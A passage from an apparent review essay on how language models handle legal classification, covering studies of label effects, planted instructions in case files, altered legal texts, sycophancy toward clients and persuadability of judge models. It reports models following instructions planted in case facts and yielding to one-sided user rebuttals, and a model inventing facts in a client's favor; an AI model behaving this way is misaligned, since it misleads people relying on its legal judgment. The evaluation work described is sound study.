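The 56% also covers very few cases. It counts only answers that were right before the attack, and less than 1% of all pairs were right both before and after. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 had the whole list right in about 2% of pairs before the attack, so there were few correct answers for the attacks to spoil. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists, GPT-5.2 still scored 0.40 out of 1 under attack.

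The 0.74 and the 6% also come from different tasks. The first used short invented cases with edited facts, and the second used long real cases with planted instructions. We therefore can't conclude from them that GPT-5.2 responds to material facts ten times better than it resists immaterial ones. The results table also includes no noise floor, so it is unclear how often the list would have changed anyway.

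LexGuard, the second system in the table, is Chen and colleagues' own remedy. It uses GPT-5.2 for reading and a separate program for checking the law:

1. Chen and colleagues translate statutes into formal conditions with the help of language models, and test the conditions on known cases.
2. One instance of GPT-5.2 reads the case as a prosecutor and another as defense counsel. Each proposes facts and possibly applicable articles.
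3. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, rejects every article whose conditions the facts don't meet.
4. If the two sides' facts conflict, the system goes back to the text and tries again.

The formal conditions leave out facts such as the defendant's sex or wealth, so these cannot influence the last check. LexGuard did better than GPT-5.2 on every measure, but it still lost about half of its correct answers to hostile text, probably because a language model still extracts the facts and reads the planted text while doing so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes at this stage carry through to the result. Their breakdown by type of attack is too small to show which attacks work, because only two to four answers in each group were right beforehand. It also puts LexGuard's accuracy before the attacks at 5% to 11%, which is hard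 to reconcile with the 16% in the main results.

A similar system for leases would have the same weak point. The four conditions of section 1-203 are easy to write as formal rules, and none of them refers to the document's title. But a model would still have to decide whether an option price is nominal, and it might be readier to accept $2,500 as a real price after reading the word "Lease" at the top of the page. The economic reality test would be harder to formalize. Chen and colleagues leave open-ended standards and case law to future work.

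One part of the study is closer to the choice between a lease and a disguised sale. Chen and colleagues grouped crimes that look alike, such as theft and fraud, and checked whether models picked the right one. When a group contained an applicable article, GPT-5.2 got the group exactly right 59% of the time, and LexGuard 89%. GPT-5.2 missed an applicable article in 39% of cases but chose a wrong look-alike in only 6%. The low rate of confusion between similar categories is mildly encouraging for the lease case.

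### When the name should change the verdict

A model can also respond too little to the name of a legal authority. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and replaced the legal authority in the question with an unrelated one. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. The question in one prompt is whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. In the other, the question is whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

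"Lease" at the top of a contract is only the parties' description of it, but "Article 3" in a question specifies the rule to apply. A model that answers "violation" whichever article the question names, because reading someone's medical letters sounds wrong, has ignored the law. So would a model that gives the same verdict on a courier under the federal wage law and under a state law with a stricter test. Changing the named rule is a should-change edit whenever the two rules lead to different outcomes.

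Sadhu and colleagues tested seven publicly downloadable models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 30 cases per comparison. When the prompt required them to name the authority, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers, but their verdicts depended on it much less. Replacing the authority changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of human-rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions, and in 43% to 50% of confidentiality agreements.

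It isn't obvious what those percentages should be, because one set of facts can violate both articles or neither. For the confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues therefore selected the 12 cases in which the correct answers differed between clauses. A model that applied the clause in the question would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models did so in 50% to 67%.

For five of the models, they also made two other edits to the human-rights cases. One reworded the question without changing its meaning, and the other added to the facts an instruction to find a violation.

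| Model | Verdict changed: question reworded | Verdict changed: Article 3 in place of Article 8 | Verdict changed: planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 58.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 40.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 36.7% | 20.0% |

The rewording column bears most directly on the second view. Between 14% and 23% of verdicts changed when the question was reworded but its meaning, the facts and the article stayed the same. That is only four to seven cases per model. Sadhu and colleagues used one fixed random seed throughout, so it is unclear how many of these verdicts would have changed from rerunning the original wording with another seed.

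Sadhu and colleagues emphasize the more alarming finding that the models gave the verdict specified in the planted instruction in 73% to 96% of cases. But half of the sampled cases were real violations, so even a model that ignored the instruction would often have given that verdict. The last column of the table is a better guide, and for three of the five models its figure is less than seven points above the one in the rewording column.

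Another of their experiments comes closest to a label swap. They took excerpts from US court decisions that cite an earlier case, replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe", and asked models to choose the correct holding from five options. The choice changed in 0% to 22% of the excerpts in which they had found a name to replace. Keeping the same answer is probably right, because the rest of the excerpt may well be enough to identify the holding. The result slightly favors the first view, since the models mostly relied on the text and not the name. However, unlike the title "Lease" on a disguised sale, "Doe v. Roe" doesn't point to a particular wrong answer.

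Sadhu and colleagues also used the models' internal states to find when each model settled on a verdict. A language model turns the text it has processed so far into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to compute the next word. At the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning, the researchers used these numbers to identify which verdict the model was leaning towards. They counted the model as committed from the first sentence after which that verdict no longer changed.

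In the human-rights cases, the models always named the article before they committed to a verdict, typically in the opening sentence. Afterwards, they named it again in only 20% to 70% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models first recite the article as a formality and then decide mainly on the facts. They concede that the pattern could also arise because the prompt told the models to name an authority, and because a model can use an article without repeating its name.

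The 70-billion-parameter model was no more responsive than the smaller ones on the human-rights cases, though it was the most responsive on the Supreme Court opinions. Even that model is much less capable than the leading commercial systems. In Posner and Saran's accident case, GPT-5 switched correctly between a rule and a standard when only the governing law changed, so not all models fail in this way.

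Doyle and Tucker's *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* uses a cleaner design for the same problem. It has 8 to 12 fact patterns in each of three areas (damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements), written so that changing the rule always changes the outcome. The model applies the majority rule among US states, then a minority rule, then a hypothetical one. It has presumably seen the majority rule most often in training and the hypothetical one least. A model that does well only on the majority rule is probably remembering the usual answer.

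Memorized examples could also distort a test of whether labels sway models. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) examined how models reason about tax law and found that contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can inflate their scores. The lease with a one-dollar purchase option is a standard teaching example. A model may recognize it and answer "security interest" whatever the contract is called, without comparing the option price with the cost of returning the machine. It could then fail on a contract with the same economic substance in which buying the machine costs $2,500 and returning it costs $4,000.

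## The view that models take over the speaker's framing

The third view holds that models adopt the speaker's framing. If so, the manufacturer and the customer could show a model the same contract, with its one-dollar option, and get different answers.

Framing can reach a model through a user's account or through advocates' arguments. A restaurant owner who asks when "our lease" on an oven ends, or a firm that asks how to pay "my contractor", has already classified the arrangement. The model gets only the account of the person it is there to help, and may favor the answer that person hopes for, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. When a judge model has to choose between two advocates arguing opposite sides, there is no user whose hopes could sway it, but it may still decide for whichever side wrote the better brief.

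### A client's account checked against the court record

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recasts 461 disputes decided by Chinese and US courts as consultations between a lawyer and a client. Legal experts turned each court opinion into pairs of facts, 5,532 in all. Each pair contains the client's version, in everyday language, and the court's finding, with the court's reasons if it disagreed with the client.

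A language model played the client and knew only the client's version. The model under test played the lawyer. It could question the client for up to ten turns and then wrote a memo on the case, without ever seeing the court record. Three other models compared the memo with both versions. Three of their measures help to separate adopting a client's story from inventing support for it:

- Coverage is the share of the facts that the memo discusses at all.
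- Fact resolution is the share that the memo discusses and also gets right, by keeping what the court accepted and correcting or qualifying what it rejected.
- Fidelity is the share of the memo's claims that have some basis in the conversation or the case materials.

A model with high coverage but low resolution has probably recorded the client's story without correcting it. Low fidelity means that the model has made things up.

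In one consultation, an employee claimed an unpaid bonus because the employer had treated them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 made no unsupported claims and covered 95% of the facts, but resolved only 10% of them. It treated a figure on the pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged a debt. A careful lawyer would have asked whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, and whether the pay-slip entry was a commitment or an accounting category. The mistake resembles a label effect because the model inferred a legal obligation from the name of a pay-slip field.

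Another client, who gave short, evasive answers, complained about an online post that accused the family of child abuse. Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps in the client's favor, treating the abuse report as fabricated and the child as identifiable from the photo, though the client had established neither. It resolved none of the facts, and its fidelity fell to 78%.

| Model | Coverage | Fact resolution | Fidelity |
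|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 58% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 52% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73% | 48% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81% | 44% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 71% | 42% | 90% |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 53% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-5.5, which ranked first of the 26 models, still mishandled about 30% of the facts it covered. Grok 4.1 Fast mishandled about 45% of those it covered, and a quarter of its claims had no support. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking mishandled about 41% of those it covered but invented little, which is consistent with repeating the client's account faithfully without testing it.

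Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap between coverage and resolution as a sign of sycophancy, but ordinary mistakes would produce the same gap. The annotators chose as the client a party whose position the court had at least partly rejected, so a model that got the law wrong would often seem to have sided with the client. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by running the same dispute again with the opposing party as the client. A model that adopts its client's framing would switch sides, while one that misunderstands the law would make the same mistake for both parties. The 95.5% agreement between the model graders and human experts also covers measures other than fact resolution and fidelity.

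Each dispute ran four times, with a client who was cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. If models gave way mainly under pressure, the adversarial clients, who push back when questioned, should have received the worst memos. The memos were in fact worst for clients who deferred to the lawyer or held information back, and adversarial clients did nearly as well as cooperative ones. Missing information seems to have done more damage than pressure. (The styles differed in how much the client disclosed as well as in tone, so the experiment can't fully separate the two.)

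The restaurant owner with the oven may well resemble the withdrawn client, and a model would learn about a purchase option only if it asked what happens at the end of the term. GPT-5.5 made only 58% of the inquiries the experts thought necessary, and Claude Opus 4.7 made 36%.

### Misleading law and one-sided summaries

A user can also give a model an inaccurate version of the law. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, used a language model to write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the relevant legal texts, and then with versions the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer. Some alterations changed a date, the scope of a provision or the ranking of two acts, and others added a distracting detail. The instructions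 allowed the models to discount material that looked misleading.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with the right texts | Correct with altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Three of these four models did worse than that, which means the altered texts led them to wrong answers they would often have avoided by answering from memory.

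The comparisons within model families don't support Molfetta and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are easier to mislead. GPT-OSS scored 13.4% with 120 billion parameters and 13.7% with 20 billion, and the 8-billion version of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the 4-billion one. The altered texts misled Llama least, but the correct ones also helped it least, so its answers may have depended less on any text.

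This may not be deference to a speaker. If a file gives the option price as $30,000, a judge should decide on that price, whatever the real contract provides. A model that accepts an altered date treats the law in much the same way. The result still matters for people who check worker status with a chatbot. If they paste in the rescinded 2024 rule, or a platform's own summary of the new one, the verdict will probably follow that text.

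Framing can also enter when a lawyer has a model summarize a case file and someone else decides the case from that summary. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They kept the decision fixed and changed the role named in the prompt, such as judge, prosecutor or defense attorney. The summaries for attorneys were more selective about facts than those for neutral roles. They also tended to favor content that suited the assigned role, even when the prompt asked for some balance.

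The prompts explain much of this difference, because Cho and colleagues told the attorneys' models to summarize the arguments that supported their client and to rebut the likely counterarguments. The difference was also modest. A third model scored the summaries for bias on a ten-point scale by looking for omissions. Summaries for a judge scored about 6.5, and those for attorneys scored about half a point higher. Cho and colleagues worry that models will start to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant summaries without being told to, but this experiment always named the role or gave none.

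A judge model can give the wrong answer because the summary it reads is slanted, even if its own reasoning is sound. Suppose a model summarizes the machine contract for the manufacturer's lawyer and leaves out the one-dollar option. A second model that reads only the summary would be right to answer "lease". Testers who examined only the second model would miss the problem.

### Two advocates before a judge model

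Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied whether argument persuades models. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal appeals courts (drawn from an existing dataset of split decisions), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Because competent judges had disagreed, neither outcome was plainly wrong.

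GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote five arguments from the facts alone, and five more after reading a summary of the arguments in the real case. No argument could exceed 300 words, and the prompt required advocates to stay faithful to the facts. This produced 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in total.

The judges were 20 model configurations, some of which were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and then named the winner. Each judge decided about 1,200 trials.

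The facts and the law of a case stayed fixed while the advocates changed. Because each advocate argued for either side at random, a judge that ignored the arguments would let every advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from that even split. For two advocates, they define pairwise persuadability as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and $n$ is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 80 of 100 trials and the other wins 20, the difference is 60, and 60 divided by 200 is 0.30. That is the distance between the winner's 80% and an even 50%. The measure runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. Population persuadability averages it over all six pairings of the four advocates, giving more weight to pairings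 with more trials.

All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning that the more successful advocate in each pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. In most cases, the strongest was GPT-5.1 and the weakest was GPT-4o.

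Some of the population score is due to chance, because the formula counts even a random lead for either advocate as persuasion. Each judge saw only about 100 trials per pairing in each version of the experiment, so a judge that chose at random would still score about 0.04. The leads in the most lopsided pairings are too large to be due to chance.

A low score can also have two different causes. A judge may have assessed the case and kept to its own view, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and choose more or less at random. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest scores in the experiment, but it is a small model and is unlikely to be the most independent of the twenty judges.

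### Swapping the order and removing one side

To see which explanation fits, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two parties and their arguments in reverse order. This should not change the verdict, since the judge reads the same words. Yet between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed. The highest rate came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, and is about the rate expected if verdicts were random. Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favored one position, either first or second.

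Some of these changes would have happened without the swap, because models vary from run to run. Suttle and Lillis compare them with how consistent each judge's verdicts were when it received no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning allowances, gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two of its runs would differ at most about 6% of the time. Swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts, so the order clearly mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two of its runs could differ as often as 15% of the time. That is more than the 11% that changed with the order, so there may be no order effect for this model. Rerunning the prompts that contain arguments, in their original order, would give a better estimate of run-to-run variation.

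Suttle and Lillis then removed one of the advocates. Each judge first decided a case without any arguments, then received GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had rejected. The argument came either in a fresh prompt that left out the earlier verdict or as a user's reply to that verdict in the same conversation.

| Judge | Population persuadability with two advocates | Verdict changed: argument in a fresh prompt | Verdict changed: argument as a user's reply |
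|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 0.10 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (no reasoning) | 0.13 | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 (more reasoning) | 0.11 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (more reasoning)* | 0.11 | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (no reasoning) | 0.19 | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 0.09 | 82% | 77% |

*The two right-hand columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro. The persuadability scores come from trials in which the advocates saw only the facts.

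GPT-5-nano accepted a one-sided argument about four times in five. Its score with two advocates was low because it had no reliable way to choose between opposing arguments, not because it was firm. GPT-5.1 and Gemini scored about as low with two advocates but rarely accepted a one-sided argument, which suggests that their answers rested on their own assessment of the case. A tester who measured only one setting would misjudge several of these models.

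### Legal content and rhetorical form

The advocates in these trials differed in what they argued as well as in how they wrote, so persuadability does not measure the effect of framing alone. If GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o because it raised a relevant point that GPT-4o had left out, the judge was right to be persuaded.

In the most direct of several tests that Suttle and Lillis ran to see whether content matters, two copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, argued against each other. One copy had read a summary of the arguments from the real case, and the other had only the facts. The copy with the real arguments won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but its share of wins ranged only from 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself. GPT-4o benefited more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if better legal material helps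 the weaker advocate, so content plays some part.

Suttle and Lillis also found that the judges were usually less persuadable on Irish cases than on US ones. They take this as a further sign that content matters, because models know US law better and should recognize a good US argument more readily. But they acknowledge in describing the design that knowledge of US law could equally have made the judges harder to persuade on US cases. With five cases per country, the difference may also come from the cases themselves.

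Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently did. The judge models seem to respond to something the graduates didn't value. The graduates are a weak standard, however, because they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 90 by chance.

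Some judges were sensitive to the number of separate arguments each side made. All four Qwen set-ups favored the side with more, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups favored the side with fewer. The number of arguments has no legal weight, though a side with a strong case may have more to argue.

Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This could work against the government in cases like *Gregory*, where the wording favored the taxpayer and the government had to argue from the statute's purpose. But advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so those submissions may have done worse because their positions were already weak. The classification is also rough, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the arguments and matched the human labels for the main argument only half the time.

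### Why models give way

Researchers disagree about what makes a model move toward a speaker's position. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models yield more to a user's rebuttal than to the same argument when they judge the two positions side by side, which suggests that the user's role in the conversation is the cause. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this account well. With the same case and set of arguments, the share of changed verdicts rose from 11% to 55% when the argument came from a user replying to the model. Suttle and Lillis attribute the rise to sycophancy that results from training models to be helpful. However, GPT-5.1 moved slightly in the opposite direction, so the effect does not hold for all language models.

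*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) links conformity to uncertainty instead. On this explanation, a model that is unsure of its answer treats the user's opinion as evidence. A user's hopes would then probably not change a model's answer about the one-dollar lease, but they could change its answer about the courier, whose two core factors conflict. This resembles the first view's defense that models waver only in contested cases.

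The split decisions can't settle the matter because all 15 cases are contested, but they do offer a clue. Without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 93% of the time. Yet after a user's reply, Claude changed 55% of its verdicts and GPT-5.1 changed 11%. If consistency is a fair sign of certainty, uncertainty doesn't explain the difference. But consistency may not be a fair sign, since a model can give the same answer every time for weak reasons.

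*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) looks for the cause of sycophancy in the wording by varying how the user phrases a claim. The distinction matters for transactions because users often don't make a claim at all. An owner might ask for a classification ("Is this a lease?") or invite agreement ("I'm sure this is a lease"), but she might also just ask, "When does my lease end?" A model could answer that last question from the payment schedule without considering whether she has a lease, which would be hard to call flattery.

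All three causes may operate at once, but they call for different remedies. If the user's role is the cause, a firm could have the model judge both sides' positions in a fresh prompt that doesn't reveal who is asking. That would do little for a model that is unsure of the law, which would need to be given the governing rule. If the wording is the cause, someone could restate the question neutrally before the model sees it, for example by replacing "my lease" with a list of the terms.

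### When a judge should change its mind

A defender of the models could object that a good judge is open to persuasion. Parties have a right to be heard, which would mean little if their arguments could not affect the outcome. Suttle and Lillis accept this. They want a judge to be open to argument without handing the decision to the better advocate, and they don't claim to know what score would be correct.

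The objection is right about some changes of verdict, but not all. Suppose the manufacturer's first brief relies on the title "Lease" and on the customer's duty to insure the machine. A second brief adds that another clause lets the customer cancel after any month. If the contract contains that clause, the firm rule in section 1-203 no longer applies, and the judge has a good reason to reconsider. A third brief repeats the first in better prose, with a confident tone and clearer headings. It gives the judge no new reason, so changing the verdict after reading it would be a mistake.

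A new legal point justifies changing a decision only if the point is correct. An advocate can also raise a new point by citing a clause that doesn't exist or misstating the effect of a nominal option. Some models followed altered EU texts, which shows that a judge model can easily fail to check whether what it is given is accurate. The advocates in the split decisions were told to be honest, so those trials reveal little about how the judges would treat a false point.

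Testers can separate proper from improper persuasion by varying either the style or the legal points of a brief while keeping the other fixed. If a better writer rewrites the brief with the same legal points, the verdict should stay the same. If the testers add one decisive point in the same style, the verdict should change. Suttle and Lillis's comparison of an advocate with and without the real arguments comes close to the second test. They did not run the first, and they say they can't quantify how much content and form each contribute.

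Suttle and Lillis also chose hard cases, split decisions in which either result is defensible and courts expect good advocacy to have some influence. The clearest test would be a question with a right answer, such as the one-dollar lease, where a competent judge should reach that answer however well the manufacturer's lawyer writes. Suttle and Lillis expect competent decision-makers to be consistent on such questions, but they did not test any.

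Improper persuasion would also tend to favor the same people. A delivery platform can pay for the strongest advocate, while a courier may write her own brief with a free, older model. In the trials, a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5 sided with the strongest advocate over the weakest about 73% of the time, even though the facts and law did not depend on who was arguing. Human judges may be no better, since good lawyers presumably win more often before them too. Suttle and Lillis did not test the same arguments on human judges, so nobody knows yet whether replacing a judge with a model would increase or reduce this advantage.

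## Whether models can see past form when text and purpose diverge

If a model showed a label effect on the one-dollar machine contract, it could have two possible explanations. The model may be unable to work out that the machine will never go back to the manufacturer, or it may be able to work this out but still go by the title unless told not to. Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT Court Brief Offers Cautionary Tale for Tax Pros Too* takes the first view, claiming that language models at the time could not tell a transaction with an economic purpose from one done for tax benefits.

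The two explanations predict different reactions to a hint. If the model has the ability, it should correctly answer a direct question, such as whether a sensible customer would pay the dollar. An instruction to classify the contract by its economic substance should remove the label effect. If the model lacks the ability, it should get the direct question wrong, and the instruction should either change nothing or push it towards giving the same answer for every contract.

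A model told to look past titles might start calling every lease a disguised sale. This would be easy to mistake for success because the label would no longer affect its answers, even though the model would also be ignoring the economics. The instruction has brought out a real ability only if the model still answers "lease" when the contract's economics make it a lease.

Nor does a failed hint prove that the ability is missing. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts and still refused to give them weight. A model could likewise see that the customer will keep the machine but believe that the title settles the matter. It would then be wrong about the law and not about the economics, and the text of section 1-203 might be enough to correct it. (A tester could also look for the unspoken answer in the model's internal states.)

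A bank that uses a model to screen equipment contracts may be able to correct its errors by adding a sentence to the prompt, but only if the model can already judge a contract by its substance and doesn't do so by default.

Nobody seems to have tried such hints on a label effect, because nobody has published a direct test of labels. The closest evidence comes from studies of rules whose wording and purpose conflict. That is a related but different problem, because it concerns a rule's text and purpose rather than a transaction's form and economic substance, though *Gregory* involved both problems.

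### The no-shoes rule

The owner of an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots breaks both the text of the rule and its purpose, and a visitor with clean bare feet breaks neither. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks only the text, and one with dirty bare feet breaks only the purpose. This last visitor is most like Evelyn Gregory, whose steps matched the statute's wording but did not serve its purpose.

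Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave cases of this kind to 115 people and four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. The cases involved rules about shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. People and models rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the person in the case had broken the rule. Some received vignettes that earlier researchers had published online. Others received matching vignettes that the experimenters wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

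Both text and purpose affected the ratings given by people and by every model. With the published vignettes, violating the text raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and violating the purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. With the new vignettes, the two effects were closer, at 2.6 to 3.5 points for text and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. People also gave slightly less weight to text in the new vignettes, although Nunes and colleagues had designed the two sets to be equivalent and predicted no difference. The models showed the same unplanned difference, which is good evidence against memorization.

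Four newer and mostly smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 235B) then rated the same cases under four system prompts, with the rating scale running in both directions. Text and purpose both affected the ratings under every variation, and text always had the larger effect. The models' average ratings correlated closely with people's, typically at about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

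That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because text and purpose agree in half of the cases. Suppose people's average ratings are 7 for dirty boots, 5 for new shoes, 3 for dirty bare feet and 1 for clean bare feet. If a model ignored purpose and answered 7, 7, 1 and 1, its ratings would still correlate with people's at 0.89. The separate effect of purpose on models' ratings is better evidence that they take it into account.

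Nunes and colleagues also looked for what shifts the balance between text and purpose. In the time-pressure experiment, people had to either answer within four seconds or wait fifteen seconds before answering. The models only read a sentence stating this requirement, which did not change how long they computed.

| What changed | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| New vignettes replaced the published ones | Slightly less weight on text | Less weight on text and more on purpose, in all eight models |
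| A fifteen-second wait replaced a four-second limit | More weight on text, less on purpose | No effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2; the human pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash; other patterns in the remaining four |
| The model reasoned for longer | Not tested | No detectable change in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash; less weight on text in Claude Sonnet 5; fewer violations found by GPT-OSS 120B |

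The time-pressure experiment asked for a yes-or-no answer, which makes the differences between models easier to see. When only the text was broken, Claude 3 Opus found a violation 89% of the time under the four-second instruction and 98% under the fifteen-second one. When only the purpose was broken, it found one 18% and 24% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was much less literal, finding a violation 54% and 70% of the time when only the text was broken, and 46% and 49% when only the purpose was. Purpose had clearly affected Claude 3 Opus's ratings in the earlier experiment, so it could take purpose into account, and its literal verdicts here seem to come from giving the text more weight.

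The models' explanations may not reveal this weighting. In a small follow-up, Nunes and colleagues read some of the reasoning that models produced before answering. It tended to rely on the rule's text even where only the purpose had been violated, and it seldom mentioned the purpose, though purpose reliably affected the verdicts in the main experiment. A tester who judged the models by their written reasoning would probably underestimate their ability to take purpose into account.

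The vignettes make the task much easier than classifying a deal. Each one states the rule's purpose and then describes a fact that plainly serves or defeats it, such as a noisy parrot in a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent noise. By contrast, a reader of the machine contract has to use the option price, the length of the term and the machine's useful life to infer that the manufacturer has no stake in what the machine will be worth. The conflict cases also have no correct answer. People can reasonably disagree about whether new shoes break a no-shoes rule, and the human answers came from online survey participants, not judges.

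### Literal readings of exceptions

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) found an even wider spread among models when a rule contained a condition or an exception. The models judged whether a helper in an emotional-support conversation had followed rules of good practice. One rule requires the helper to ask about the client's situation before giving advice, unless the client has asked for advice.

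In 36 of the cases, the client expressed the exception only indirectly, for instance by saying, "I wish somebody would tell me what to do." Read literally, this statement is not a request for advice, so the rule still applies, but the rule's writer presumably meant the exception to cover it. Han and Kim counted how often each model's verdict matched the literal reading, with the rule written in Korean or in English.

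| Model | Literal verdicts, Korean rule | Literal verdicts, English rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 43% | 47% |

Chance doesn't explain most of this spread, because five of the six models, all but GPT-5.4 nano, usually gave the same verdict when a request was repeated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 became 13 points more literal when the rule was in Korean, which suggests that how literally a model applies a rule can depend on how the rule is written.

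The figures show what the models do by default, since the instructions did not tell them to follow the writer's intention. They can't be read as error rates, because Claude drafted the rules, the cases and the "intended" readings, and no human reviewed them before the experiment. The models could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable", so a verdict that departs from the literal reading need not match the intended one. Rules for supportive conversation also differ greatly from commercial law, where a literal reading of the bright-line lease test is correct.

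One of Han and Kim's examples complicates the distinction between a model that cannot see past form and one that does not. A Korean rule stated that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but it applied the rule backwards and returned the verdict "violated". A model could fail on the machine contract in the same way, by answering every question about the option correctly and still misclassifying the contract. Its answers would then show that it could work out the economics but didn't use them in its classification.

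*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had judge models apply rules for the conduct of AI systems, with instructions to read them narrowly or broadly, or with no instruction on how to read them. Without an instruction, most models leaned towards the broad reading, unlike GPT-5.4 nano. This varied with the rule, as most models read one about being "ethical and moral" more narrowly, while broad readings dominated for one about reducing existential risks. How a model reads one rule is therefore weak evidence of how it will read another.

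### Following the letter of the tax code

Tax shelters are a harder test because their designers choose each step to fit the wording of the law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, by the tax scholar Andrew Blair-Stanek and two computer scientists, is the main experiment on them. It covers 36 strategies, 29 of them from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list of transactions it treats as abusive. For each strategy, the researchers supplied the legal texts that make it possible, the taxpayer's starting position and goals, the steps, and an analysis of why the steps arguably work.

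Models first had to check whether strategies met their goals. The researchers asked whether the claim that a strategy did so was "viable", meaning that it had a reasonable legal basis, or whether it was "correct", which is a stricter standard. They then asked the same about versions with one step swapped to make the strategy fail. The table shows how many of 36 strategies each model accepted without seeing the written analysis.

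| Model | Original called viable | Original called correct | Sabotaged version called viable | Sabotaged version called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

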